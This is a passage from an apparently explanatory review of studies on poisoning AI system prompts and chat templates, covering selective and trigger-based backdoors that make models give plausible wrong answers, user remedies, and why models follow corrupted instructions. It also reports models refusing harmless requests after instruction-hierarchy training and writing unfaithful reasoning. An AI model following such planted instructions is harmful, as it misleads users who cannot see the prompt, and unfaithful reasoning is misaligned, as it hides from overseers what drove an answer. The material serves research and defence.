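| Llama2-13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3 | 52.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 99.6 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.0 |

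Every model's score fell more on the target questions than on the others. DeepSeek-7B lost about 72 points on its targets and 8 on the other questions. GPT-4o-mini lost 47 points on its targets and did slightly better on the other questions, although ten targets are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The evidence is weakest for Llama2-7B, because rewording the target questions had apparently cut its score to 54.0 before any poisoning.

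The attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo was selective but fairly weak, lowering the model's score by 30 points on the targeted questions and 8 on the rest. Pham and Le instead compare the two scores after poisoning, and by that measure the attack failed, because the model still did better on the targets. Comparing each score with its own starting point is fairer because they had selected targets the model could answer, so those scores started near 100 while the others started at 69.2.

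The damage to other questions was larger than "minimal" suggests. Llama2-13B lost 18 points on them, and Pham and Le put the loss at about 20 points for both that model and Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen, that figure matches the drop from a baseline they label "NSP", presumably the model with no system prompt, which scored 70.3. Compared with the handwritten prompt, Qwen lost only 6 points. But someone who downloads a poisoned prompt has no clean copy to compare it with, and might blame even an 18-point loss on an ordinary weakness of the model.

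Pham and Le attribute the wider damage to an unavoidable trade-off, in which changing a model's answers on one subject also disturbs its answers on related subjects. They found that building the prompt with more ordinary questions did not recover the lost accuracy. A shortage of such questions is therefore an unlikely cause, but this doesn't establish the trade-off. If they are right, accuracy should fall most on questions close in meaning to the target, which could be tested by comparing close and distant questions. They also tested Qwen2.5 models from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones kept more of their ordinary accuracy under attack. Selective poisoning could therefore be harder to notice in a more capable model.

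In a further test, the adversary chose the false answer as well as the question. Pham and Le used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They built each prompt using questions with two possible answers, then tested whether it still worked when the model answered in its own words. A higher F1 score here means closer agreement with the adversary's answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 84.0, but the results for the OpenAI models include no score without poisoning, so it is unclear how much the attack contributed. Its contribution may be modest, because models repeat many common misconceptions without an attack. Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.2 with the poisoned prompt, compared with 48.2 in the "NSP" condition.

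All these questions test factual knowledge in a single exchange, so they don't show whether an adversary could, for example, spoil a tutor's answers about percentages while keeping its algebra intact. The decimal exemplars suggest one way to do this. They use a wrong method that still gives the right answer to many questions, so the adversary needn't do anything more to limit the errors to some questions. A teacher who tried a few comparisons between decimals with equal numbers of digits would see no errors.

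### Hidden triggers and newer models

An adversary can also make the damage depend on a phrase in the user's message. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes doing this through the chat template, a file distributed with an open model that arranges the system prompt and messages into the model's input format. The poisoned template adds an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the chosen phrase appears. The test used factual questions, with 500 samples per model in each condition.

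With a clean template, the models answered 89.6% of questions correctly on average. When the phrase appeared, accuracy fell sharply in nearly all of them, and Llama-3.1-70B dropped to 0.2%, or one correct answer in 500. The wrong answers were fluent and confident. This attack is close to Guo and Cai's direct contradiction, but it uses the template instead of the system prompt, and it caused a similar drop on other models and another kind of question. The result supports their finding that a plain instruction is enough, but it can't confirm their figures for mathematics, code or exemplars.

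No one appears to have independently repeated Guo and Cai's experiment on MATH and HumanEval, or published a test of their three attacks on a model released in 2026. Better training in following the instruction hierarchy would not necessarily help newer models, because it teaches them to prioritise the system prompt, which is the text these attacks corrupt. A newer model might still recognise that an instruction makes no sense for a mathematics tutor, but only a test could show whether this would outweigh its training to follow the system prompt.

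The closest evidence on current models concerns backdoors, which are planted responses to hidden triggers, in models that reason about code. *AKRASIA* (2026) reports that one such attack on Claude-Sonnet-5 succeeded 92.0% of the time, averaged over five kinds of trigger, including comments and dead code, while the model's accuracy averaged 95.8%. The attack's success rate doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose under a poisoned system prompt. It also varies greatly between models. With one kind of trigger, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on Gemini-3.5-flash and 16.9% on GPT-5.5, so Gemini-2.5-flash's losses may not apply to other models.

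## Can a user restore accuracy by asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding correct examples?

A pupil who uses a tutoring service can't see or edit its system prompt, but in her own message she could ask the tutor to work step by step or paste in a couple of solved problems from her textbook. Guo and Cai tested whether such additions restore accuracy, using Gemini-2.5-flash, 500 MATH problems, an explicit system prompt and separate questions. In different runs, the user's message included "Let's think step by step", two examples with correct answers, or two examples that also showed correct reasoning.

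Asking for step-by-step reasoning restored almost none of the lost accuracy. The table compares Gemini's accuracy with and without this request under two of the poisoned prompts. The uplifts and recovery fractions are calculated from these accuracies, with losses measured from the clean score of 93.2%.

| Exemplars in the system prompt | Without the request | With the request | Uplift | Recovery fraction |
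|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2.4% (12 problems) | 1.8% (9 problems) | −0.6 points | −0.7% |
| Flawed reasoning | 1.8% (9 problems) | 2.4% (12 problems) | +0.6 points | +0.7% |

### A difference of three problems

The request lowered the number of problems solved by three in one row and raised it by three in the other. Across both rows, Gemini solved 21 problems in 1,000 attempts without the request and the same number with it.

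Chance easily produces differences this small. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of problems in each condition, the standard error of the difference between independent samples is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With accuracies of 1.8% and 2.4% on 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 1.8 points, three times the observed difference. Guo and Cai apparently used the same problems in both conditions, so a stricter analysis would count only the problems on which the result changed. The evidence for a real effect would be strongest if exactly three problems changed, all in the same direction. Even then, if the request did nothing and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way 25% of the time.

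At the upper end of the margin, the request would have recovered about 2.4 of the 91.4 points lost under the exemplars with flawed reasoning, which is less than 3%. The experiment is too small to tell whether the request helps or hurts slightly, but large enough to rule out a useful gain in accuracy for this model and these prompts.

### Does the request strengthen the attack?

Guo and Cai describe a "battle of reasoning" and argue that asking for steps reinforces the attacker's logic. If so, the request should do the most harm when the poisoned examples contain reasoning, but the number of correct answers rose by three in that condition.

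That rise isn't good evidence against the claim either. Gemini gave only nine correct answers under those exemplars, so its accuracy could not have fallen much further even if the request had made it follow the bad reasoning much more closely. A better test would use a task where the flawed method leads to predictable mistakes, as in the decimal comparisons. If asking for steps increased the errors on pairs like 7.18 and 7.8 but not on pairs like 7.18 and 7.25, where the method gives the right answer, that would be evidence that the request reinforces the flawed method. A drop in the overall score on mixed problems could have many other causes.

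Guo and Cai class Gemini-2.5-flash as a reasoning model, so it may well have worked through the problems in both conditions. The comparison still suits the pupil, who can add the phrase but probably can't change the model's settings, but it is weaker evidence about whether reasoning itself protects a model.

The model would have had to disregard the corrupted exemplars to recover 90 points under a poisoned prompt, but "Let's think step by step" contains no instruction to do so.

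### Correct examples against poisoned ones

Correct examples at least give the model something to follow instead of the adversary's, but Guo and Cai describe their benefit as marginal. Two correct examples might also have added almost nothing to Gemini's score without an attack, since worked examples did little for strong models in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

The user's examples were also probably outnumbered. The program that wrote the poisoned prompts first listed several misleading approaches to the task and then produced examples of each, while the user supplied two examples. It is unknown whether ten or twenty correct examples would work better, but this would be easy to test. If accuracy rose steadily as correct examples were added, that would suggest the model's answers depend on the balance between correct and poisoned examples. If accuracy stayed near 2%, the placement of the poisoned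 examples in the system prompt would be a more likely explanation for the failure.

In the earlier version of the study, Guo and Cai tested several remedies available to users on DeepSeek-V3, whose poisoned system prompt contained examples with flawed reasoning. They chose decimal comparison and vulnerability detection because the attack worked especially well on those tasks. A general request for step-by-step reasoning failed here too, but in decimal comparison the model avoided the error when the user's message gave the correct steps in detail. For 7.8 and 7.18, such steps might tell the model to write 7.8 as 7.80 and then compare 80 with 18.

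Results were worse for vulnerability detection. The user's message hinted at the categories of vulnerability the code might contain, but the flawed reasoning in the system prompt still heavily affected the model's answers. Guo and Cai conclude that more detailed help is more likely to reduce the damage but does not remove it entirely.

They report these outcomes in words, without accuracies or numbers of questions, so we can't calculate a recovery fraction. The help also differed between the two tasks. The user supplied a complete procedure for decimals, but only a list of vulnerability types for code, with no method for finding them. The poisoned exemplars did contain a method, though a bad one. A fairer comparison would give the model an equally explicit method for auditing code. Until someone tries that, the failure doesn't show that accuracy on vulnerability detection can't be restored.

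Detailed steps worked for comparing decimals, while two correct example solutions barely helped on MATH. The tasks may explain the difference. A single rule covers every comparison of two decimals, but on MATH, a solution about the roots of a quadratic does not show how to find the area of a triangle. The two experiments also used different models, which could account for some of the gap.

### What the user has to know already

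Adding correct steps works best for people who depend least on the model, because users have to supply the steps themselves. A pupil who can explain why 7.8 is larger than 7.18 doesn't need to ask the tutor which is larger. For a varied set of homework, she would need a sound method for each kind of problem, which is roughly what she came to the tutor to learn.

A user who knows a method may still want a model to apply it, though. An accountant, for example, may know exactly how to classify an expense but want software to classify thousands of them. Writing out the procedure once takes little effort, and the model's work remains valuable. The decimal result suggests that such a user might recover much of the lost accuracy, provided that one procedure covers all the cases.

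Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. The pupil can substitute a proposed root into her equation, and a programmer can run a function on a few inputs. These checks don't make the poisoned tutor more accurate, but repeated failures give the user a reason to try another service, whose system prompt the adversary may not have reached. For most people, switching is more promising than trying to counter the corrupted prompt. But the user has to notice the errors first, which is harder when the adversary corrupts only a few chosen answers.

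### When the user's message is itself misleading

A user's additions can also do harm. For example, a pupil might paste in a classmate's wrong answer, or copy a question along with a misleading note beside it. Experiments that add false statements like these to a prompt test whether the model tends to correct them in its later reasoning.

*Unspoken Hints* (2025) tested correct and incorrect hints in prompts for mathematics and logic problems. Correct hints improved accuracy on every dataset, and helped most where the model did badly without them. Models were fairly resilient to incorrect hints on advanced mathematics, but less so on mid-level mathematics and on some logic tasks, where Gemini-2.0-Flash was especially vulnerable. Correct hints are of limited use to a user with a hard problem, because writing one requires knowing part of the answer.

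The study also examined whether the models acknowledged the hints in their written reasoning. They acknowledged correct hints written as equations more than 80% of the time on two mathematics datasets. For simpler correct hints, the rate was often below 10%, even though accuracy improved. A user who reads a model's reasoning could therefore miss what influenced the answer. Models also often acknowledged complex hints that were wrong, and accuracy fell, so mentioning a hint does not show that the model has checked it.

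A misleading passage in the question can lower accuracy substantially while still leaving many answers correct. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an added passage designed to mislead. The passage lowered average accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%. The standard error of this fall is 2.8 points, which implies a 95% range of roughly 7.5 to 18.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

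The models' explanations stayed coherent and their answers stayed consistent across five rounds of testing. Asking the same question several times can expose random errors, but the misleading passage was present every time, so a user who trusted a recurring answer could be misled. A poisoned system prompt is also present each time a pupil repeats her question, so agreement among the answers would be no more reassuring.

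These models kept about four-fifths of their clean accuracy, while Gemini kept about a fiftieth of its clean accuracy under the poisoned exemplars. The experiments used different models, questions and kinds of false text, so we can't infer from them how much worse corruption is in the system prompt than in the user's message. Measuring that would require testing the same exemplars separately in each place.

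### Recovering from a wrong step

Step-by-step reasoning repairs some errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked 13 models to finish partial solutions to GSM8K problems, some of which contained a calculation with an altered result. In one problem, a player joins nine groups with four other people in each, and the altered solution gives nine times four as 15 instead of 36. The correct solution then subtracts three repeated encounters to reach 33. A model that continues from 15 in the same way will answer 12.

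Arithmetic errors of this kind cut the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, while GPT 5.2 lost 7% and Qwen3 235B lost 3%. Each kind of change was tested on only 100 problems, which is too few to rank the two large models but enough to show that the gap between small and large models is not due to chance. A large model can often finish a solution correctly even after reading an error in it.

Other changes did less damage to small models. Removing steps lowered their accuracy by about 10%, and adding irrelevant remarks to the solution lowered it by 0 to 6%. Changing units had a more persistent effect, lowering the accuracy of even mid-sized models by more than 5%, although the altered lines were mathematically valid.

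Aravindan and Kejriwal also tested a false claim attributed to the problem's author, which lowered small models' accuracy by about 10%. Their example is easy to reject because it says the author believes three-quarters of a 4,000-gallon tank is −8,528, just after giving the correct figure of 3,000. A plausible wrong number without the correct one beside it would be a harder test of whether models defer to authority. Aravindan and Kejriwal cite work by Mammen and colleagues in which false endorsements from experts made models less accurate and more confident.

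Models trained to reason appear to recover well from errors in their own work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains of reasoning from nine open models and altered them at five points, from near the beginning to near the end. Some of the changes inserted a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. The model that had written the chain then continued it eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

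By this measure the models were nearly perfect in most cases. Larger models did better, and early interference did more damage than late interference. But recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions lengthened the reasoning by more than 200% in some settings, so a model might reach an application's token limit before it finished correcting itself.

Some features of the test made recovery easier. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. The false statements could also be easy to disprove. One invented fact was that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than the number formed by putting a 5 in front of the original number. For 10, this rule gives 500 instead of 90, so a model can reject it with one line of arithmetic.

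The paper's example of a wrong step is correct. The problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it, and the inserted step only restates this condition. If the language model that wrote these steps often produced harmless ones, the results overstate how well the tested models recover from real mistakes.

Von Recum and colleagues link recovery to expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Rewriting the reasoning in other words removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy. Some other changes prompted more of them, and the models recovered. The experiment didn't test whether asking the tutor to doubt its work would help. The rewriting altered everything the model had written up to that point, while the other changes affected only the latest step, so something other than the missing doubt may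 have lowered accuracy.

The evidence is less encouraging when false material comes before the model's own reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues cite two such findings. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models struggle to recover when the beginning of the chain is misleading, and Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that flawed worked examples in the prompt can increase errors. These setups are closer to a poisoned system prompt, which the model reads before it starts on the problem, than to a single bad step in the middle of sound work. After a single bad step, the model still has its earlier correct steps and has no standing instruction to prefer the bad one.

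Training can improve recovery a little, though only a developer can provide it. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on competition problems whose solutions began with one deliberate error. The training rewarded the model only if it still reached the right answer. On new problems with flawed openings, the model solved 24%, compared with 20% for a conventionally trained version, and it was no less accurate on ordinary problems. Training on reasoning errors helped more than training on calculation errors, and a mixture of the two worked best.

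## Why does step-by-step reasoning follow a corrupted instruction?

Gemini-2.5-flash could solve most of the MATH problems it got wrong under the poisoned prompts, as its score with a clean system prompt shows. Existing research suggests four possible reasons why its reasoning failed. The model may be following an instruction to answer wrongly, or copying a faulty method from the examples. Components of the network that repeat earlier patterns may be reproducing wrong answers. Or training may never have encouraged the model to question text already in its input. More than one of these can be true, and a direct contradiction may work differently from a set of poisoned examples.

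### Obedience to the system prompt

Gemini gave about as few correct answers in mathematics after a direct contradiction as it did after the exemplars, even though a direct contradiction contains no examples to copy and no reasoning to continue. Guo and Cai attribute the success of their attacks to a "hierarchical bias", meaning that models prioritize the system prompt over the user.

Developers train this bias into models on purpose. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were vulnerable because they often gave a system prompt no more weight than text from users or web pages. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the sources and to treat a lower-ranking instruction differently depending on whether it was compatible with higher-ranking ones.

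For compatible instructions, "The Instruction Hierarchy" splits a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, places them at different levels of priority, and trains the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it cannot proceed. In the paper's own tests, the training improved defence against system prompt extraction by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests.

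In one of their training examples, a user message demands that a hobby adviser recommend underwater ironing to everyone, whatever their interests, and the correct response is to refuse. If an adversary put the same demand in the system prompt, that prompt's top rank would favour following it.

The same rule could explain why asking for steps helps so little. A pupil's "Let's think step by step" concerns how the tutor should work, so the model can follow both it and a system prompt that asks for wrong answers. If she instead writes "Make sure the answer is correct", her request conflicts with the system prompt, and training makes the model more likely to ignore it.

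Ordinary training data may strengthen the habit. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models now learn from many recorded and synthetic conversations in which the assistant almost always does what the system prompt asks. A model could therefore learn to obey system prompts even if nobody trained it specifically to.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published training method has more than three or four levels of instruction priority or penalises serious violations more heavily than minor ones. A finer ranking could put a rule against deceiving users above the developer's instructions. This might protect the pupil, but only if the adversary could not alter that rule too.

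Results from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, are consistent with obedience as the explanation. It lost about half its correct answers in mathematics under a direct contradiction, while Gemini lost nearly all of them. Guo and Cai suggest that the older model may be less sensitive to system-level directions. But GPT-3.5-turbo solved only about a quarter of the problems before the contradiction was added, and the two models differ in many other ways.

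### Distinguishing obedience from confusion

Near-zero accuracy is better explained by the model following the corrupted instruction than by the instruction confusing it. A confused model should still get some easy problems right, as models did on the economics questions that came with a misleading passage. MATH includes basic algebra, and Gemini got nearly all of it wrong.

The score alone can't show whether the model followed the corrupted instruction, because a random guess at a MATH answer is almost always wrong too. The model may also have declined to answer. A second language model wrote the direct contradiction by summarising the purpose of the original prompt and stating its opposite. The opposite of "solve the problem" could be "solve it incorrectly" or "do not solve it", and a scorer would mark either response wrong.

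A multiple-choice test would help show whether the model identifies right answers and then avoids them. With four options, guessing gives an average score of 25%, with a standard error of about 2 points on 500 questions. If a direct contradiction pushed the score down to 5%, the model must have identified many of the right answers in order to avoid them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning might then lower the score further by helping the model find the answer to avoid.

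The model's written reasoning would provide more direct evidence. On the pencil problem, a model following the corrupted instruction might calculate that 84 minus 59 is 25 and then give 26 as its answer, whereas a confused model might never reach 25. Guo and Cai report accuracies but not the model's reasoning, so their results don't show which happened.

This test is better at confirming obedience than at ruling it out, because a model can write reasoning to fit an answer it was already likely to give. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. When such cues pointed to a wrong answer, models still wrote detailed arguments for it. In another experiment, researchers inserted an answer into the prompt. Models usually chose and justified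 that answer, but their explanations almost never acknowledged the hint's influence.

An obedient tutor could likewise write "84 minus 59 is 26" without writing 25. Models trained to reason give more faithful accounts of how they reach an answer, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) concludes that these accounts are still not entirely reliable. In its example, a model answers "no" to two opposite questions about which of two places is further south.

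### Copying a flawed method

Exemplars can also cause errors without any sign that wrong answers are wanted. Guo and Cai's decimal exemplars reach right answers by comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. A model that learns this method will make mistakes while following what looks like sound instruction.

We can work out exactly when the method fails. Take two decimals with the same whole part, one with a single digit after the point, d₁, and the other with two digits, which form the number d₂. The correct method puts both in hundredths, so it compares 10d₁ with d₂. The flawed method compares d₁ with d₂. The two methods choose opposite numbers as the larger when

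d₁ < d₂ < 10d₁

For 7.8 and 7.18, d₁ is 8 and d₂ is 18. Because 18 lies between 8 and 80, the flawed method wrongly ranks 7.18 as larger. For 7.1 and 7.25, d₂ is 25, which is greater than both 1 and 10, so the method gives the right answer.

A model that copies the method should therefore fail on 7.8 and 7.18 but succeed on 7.1 and 7.25, while a model told to answer wrongly should fail on both pairs. Some models may get decimals of unequal length wrong anyway, so the test would also need their scores on the same pairs under a clean prompt.

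As described earlier, DeepSeek-V3 compared decimals correctly once the user supplied detailed steps, which supports the copying explanation. If the model had been trying to answer wrongly, a correct method from the user should not have helped much. The result also shows that the model doesn't always follow the system prompt, since it used the user's method even though the adversary's ranked higher.

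Copying is a less convincing explanation for the collapse on MATH. Learning a false method for solving quadratic equations wouldn't by itself make a model get a probability question wrong, so a few such methods would be unlikely to spoil almost every problem across algebra, geometry and probability. The model would have to generalise from particular mistakes to a broader rule, such as that answers here should be wrong.

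### Imitation inside the network

Researchers can look for the source of such errors inside an open model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, many of which contain attention heads that draw information from earlier in the text. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examined what happens in these layers when the examples in a prompt have false labels.

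The experiments used 14 text classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The main experiment swapped the labels consistently, so every positive example was marked negative and vice versa. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was about 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 such examples than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the false label that the examples paired with that kind of text, which suggests that it was imitating the examples rather than being confused by them.

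Halawi and colleagues then decoded the model's predictions from its intermediate layers. In GPT-J, true and false examples led to similar accuracy until around layers 13 and 14, where the results diverged on all but two datasets. After that point, false examples made the predictions worse. The researchers call this "overthinking" because stopping at an earlier layer would have given better predictions. The table shows average accuracy with the later layers removed.

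| Model | Correct labels | False labels | False labels, later layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

For GPT-J, removing these layers recovered 10.3 of the 28.1 points lost, or 37%. The gains for the other two models were 2.7 and 0.9 points, which are small given a standard error of about 1.5 points on each score.

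Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect of false examples in GPT-J to a few attention heads in the later layers. In a toy task, the examples labelled vegetables such as tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the model reached "beet", these heads attended to the "sport" labels after the other vegetables and made the same label more likely. Removing five of them, about 1% of the model's heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy task, so the improvement on other tasks suggests that the heads copy labels on many tasks.

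This is the most direct causal evidence for any of the four explanations, but it comes from tasks with a small, fixed set of labels, where the models chose a label without writing out any reasoning. A head that copies "sport" from one vegetable to the next can't produce a suitable wrong answer to a new geometry problem in the same way, because the answers in the exemplars belong to other problems. If simple copying caused the MATH errors, many of the model's answers would match those in its exemplars, which would be easy to check. If they don't match, the network would have to be imitating something more abstract, and the study doesn't show that these heads can do that.

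A stronger test would be to poison the system prompt of an open model and then remove the attention heads that copy false answers. If imitation causes the errors, removing those heads should restore accuracy when the prompt contains poisoned exemplars, but not when it contains a direct contradiction, which has no examples to imitate. Guo and Cai tested only commercial models whose internals are not public, so their experiment would first have to be repeated on an open model.

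Obeying instructions and imitating examples may be less separate than this test requires. In a preliminary analysis, Halawi and colleagues found the same overthinking pattern when a prompt contained an injected instruction instead of false examples. Both kinds of text might therefore cause the network's later layers to override a better earlier prediction.

### Training that never includes a corrupted context

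A model may also follow bad reasoning because its training never taught it to check the text it continues. Developers often train reasoning models with verifiable rewards, which give the model 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training normally uses clean contexts, so it doesn't directly teach a model when to distrust its input.

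The researchers tested four open models on GSM8K problems that each model had solved in all four attempts. They cut off a correct solution partway through and had GPT-5 replace the next passage, about a tenth of the solution, with a plausible but misleading one. The tested model then had to finish the solution from there. Before further training, the models reached the right answer only 12% to 15% of the time.

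To train the models to recover, Li and colleagues had each one play two roles. As the polluter, it corrupted a passage and earned a reward if the solution failed. As the solver, it earned a reward for reaching the right answer anyway. The difficulty was that the solver rarely succeeded at first. The training method scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

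If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues therefore showed the model the sound and corrupted passages side by side and asked it to write a repair. They then trained it to produce that repair from the corrupted passage alone. The table shows how often each model recovered.

| Model | Before training | Trained with rewards only | Trained with repairs as well |
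|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 95.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 98.7% |

The solver's prompt never told it to look for errors, so the improvement came from training. Accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems also rose. These results suggest that the models' earlier mistakes came more from not checking for errors than from weak mathematical ability.

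But the scores before training may be too low. Li and colleagues also tested the models on mildly reworded CommonsenseQA questions, again using only questions the models had answered correctly in all four attempts. Qwen3-8B scored 22.1%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Mild rewording should not reduce a capable model to guessing, so a fault in the evaluation, such as a scorer that rejected some answer formats, could have lowered this score and perhaps others.

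In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) found much better recovery with two of the same models. They interrupted a model's correct reasoning with part of its reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that all 15 of their models could solve reliably, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered 60.6% of the time and DeepScaleR-1.5B 82.4%. The type of interruption probably explains much of the difference. A model can detect a switch to another question without checking any arithmetic, but it has to redo a step to reject a plausible error.

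Li and Goyal's results also suggest that clean training alone doesn't make models follow bad reasoning. The models they tested had all gone through standard training, in which a model reasons alone, yet their recovery rates in mathematics ranged from 29.3% to 98.4%. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B are both versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that received further reinforcement learning on mathematics. They recovered more often than the original, at 82.4% and 88.0% respectively, so reinforcement learning can improve recovery even when it isn't designed to.

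The source of the training data also matters. Li and Goyal found that a model trained on another model's solutions inherited that model's weakness in recovering, even if every solution was correct.

Models also do not follow all the reasoning they see. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested three models on AIME problems and found that they sometimes disregarded correct solutions they had been given and reasoned their way to wrong answers. A model that relied on all visible reasoning should have kept those solutions. In Li and Goyal's study, partial solutions from stronger models also gave little help on hard mathematics problems, with success rates no higher than 9.2% on the problems the models had in common, though those problems may have been too hard to finish.

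Models may rely more on a stated answer than on the steps before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a model correct reasoning that ended with either the right answer or a wrong one. Accuracy was 97% with the right answer and 28% with the wrong one, which the model repeated in 63% of 500 trials. When the reasoning had no stated answer, the model scored 58%, compared with 6% with only the question. So it could often work out the answer from the steps, but usually gave the stated answer when there was one.

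In experiments that corrupt a model's reasoning, the corrupted text may also state a wrong answer, which the model may copy while ignoring the steps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids this by using GPT-5 to remove the conclusion from a correct piece of reasoning and make small edits, such as adding a negation, so that the remaining steps imply the opposite answer without stating it. If the tested model then gives the wrong answer, it can't have copied it from the text.

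None of these studies poisoned a system prompt. Researchers could next test the models that Li and colleagues trained against each of Guo and Cai's attacks. If poisoned exemplars work because models don't check their input, the training should restore much of the lost accuracy. A direct contradiction should still work, because a model can follow it without treating a false mathematical claim as true.

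### When the content of the examples matters

The copying and imitation explanations both assume that models pay attention to what the examples contain. Research on few-shot chain-of-thought prompting casts some doubt on this. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) found that worked examples with illogical reasoning improved a model's performance on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, about as much as logically valid ones did. It also found logical errors in some of the supposedly valid examples that earlier studies had used.

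*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reached a similar conclusion using GSM8K and other questions. When the examples contained invalid steps, models still scored fairly high and wrote reasoning much like what they wrote after valid examples. Incoherent or irrelevant wording did more harm. On the study's five measures, scores ranged from 39.4 to 44.4 with invalid steps and from 24.1 to 35.2 with incoherent wording. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing what a worked solution looks like.

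Wrong answers may have done most of the harm in the flawed exemplars that Guo and Cai used on MATH. The two earlier studies made the reasoning in their exemplars invalid, but Guo and Cai's exemplars also ended in wrong answers. Adding flawed reasoning to exemplars with wrong answers made no clear difference to Gemini's score.

The decimal exemplars can't work this way, because their answers are right. Their reasoning is invalid, but it is a complete method that a model can apply to the next question. An illogical step in a word problem about chocolates usually doesn't suggest such a method. If someone writes that 32 plus 42 is 74 and then subtracts 35 for no reason, a model can copy the layout and still solve a different problem correctly.

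The consistency of the mistakes matters too. Halawi and colleagues found that, with 40 examples, consistently swapped labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points compared with correct ones. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and swapping only half the labels lowered it by 12. The gap between true and false examples also grew on most datasets as they added examples. A repeated mistake can look like part of the task because, unlike random mistakes, it gives the model a reliable pattern to follow.

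To separate these effects, researchers could test one model on four sets of examples, combining valid or invalid steps with right or wrong answers, each with and without an instruction to follow the examples. If accuracy collapsed only when the answers were wrong, the flawed steps would matter little. If it also collapsed when the answers were right but the steps demonstrated a reusable false method, checking the answers in the examples would not be enough to make a prompt safe. If it collapsed only when the prompt told the model to follow the examples, obedience to that instruction would better explain even the effect of poisoned examples.

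## Are reasoning models more vulnerable or less?

The earlier version of Guo and Cai's study found that exemplars with flawed reasoning misled reasoning models less than other models, but the later version concluded that reasoning models are harmed most. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models resisted planted instructions better when they reasoned for longer. These findings can all be correct because the experiments corrupted different parts of the prompt and left the models with different instructions to check the corrupted part against.

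### Two versions, two kinds of exemplar

In the earlier version, direct contradiction worked on every model, so the two versions disagree only about flawed reasoning. Guo and Cai described the flawed-reasoning attack as typically effective on ordinary "generative" models, moderately effective on large reasoning models and not very effective on a small one. They observed that the large reasoning models could work out correct steps, detect that these conflicted with the exemplars, and then hesitate over the final answer.

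The small model, DeepSeek-R1:70B, seems to have resisted because it couldn't follow the flawed method. Guo and Cai thought that such models often lack the capacity to do so. This reason is less reassuring, because a model like that might also fail to follow a good method that a developer supplied.

The comparison is also harder to interpret because they counted GPT-4o as a reasoning model, although OpenAI did not train it to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. Without GPT-4o, the evidence on reasoning models comes from two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, and they reported the results as symbols rather than accuracies.

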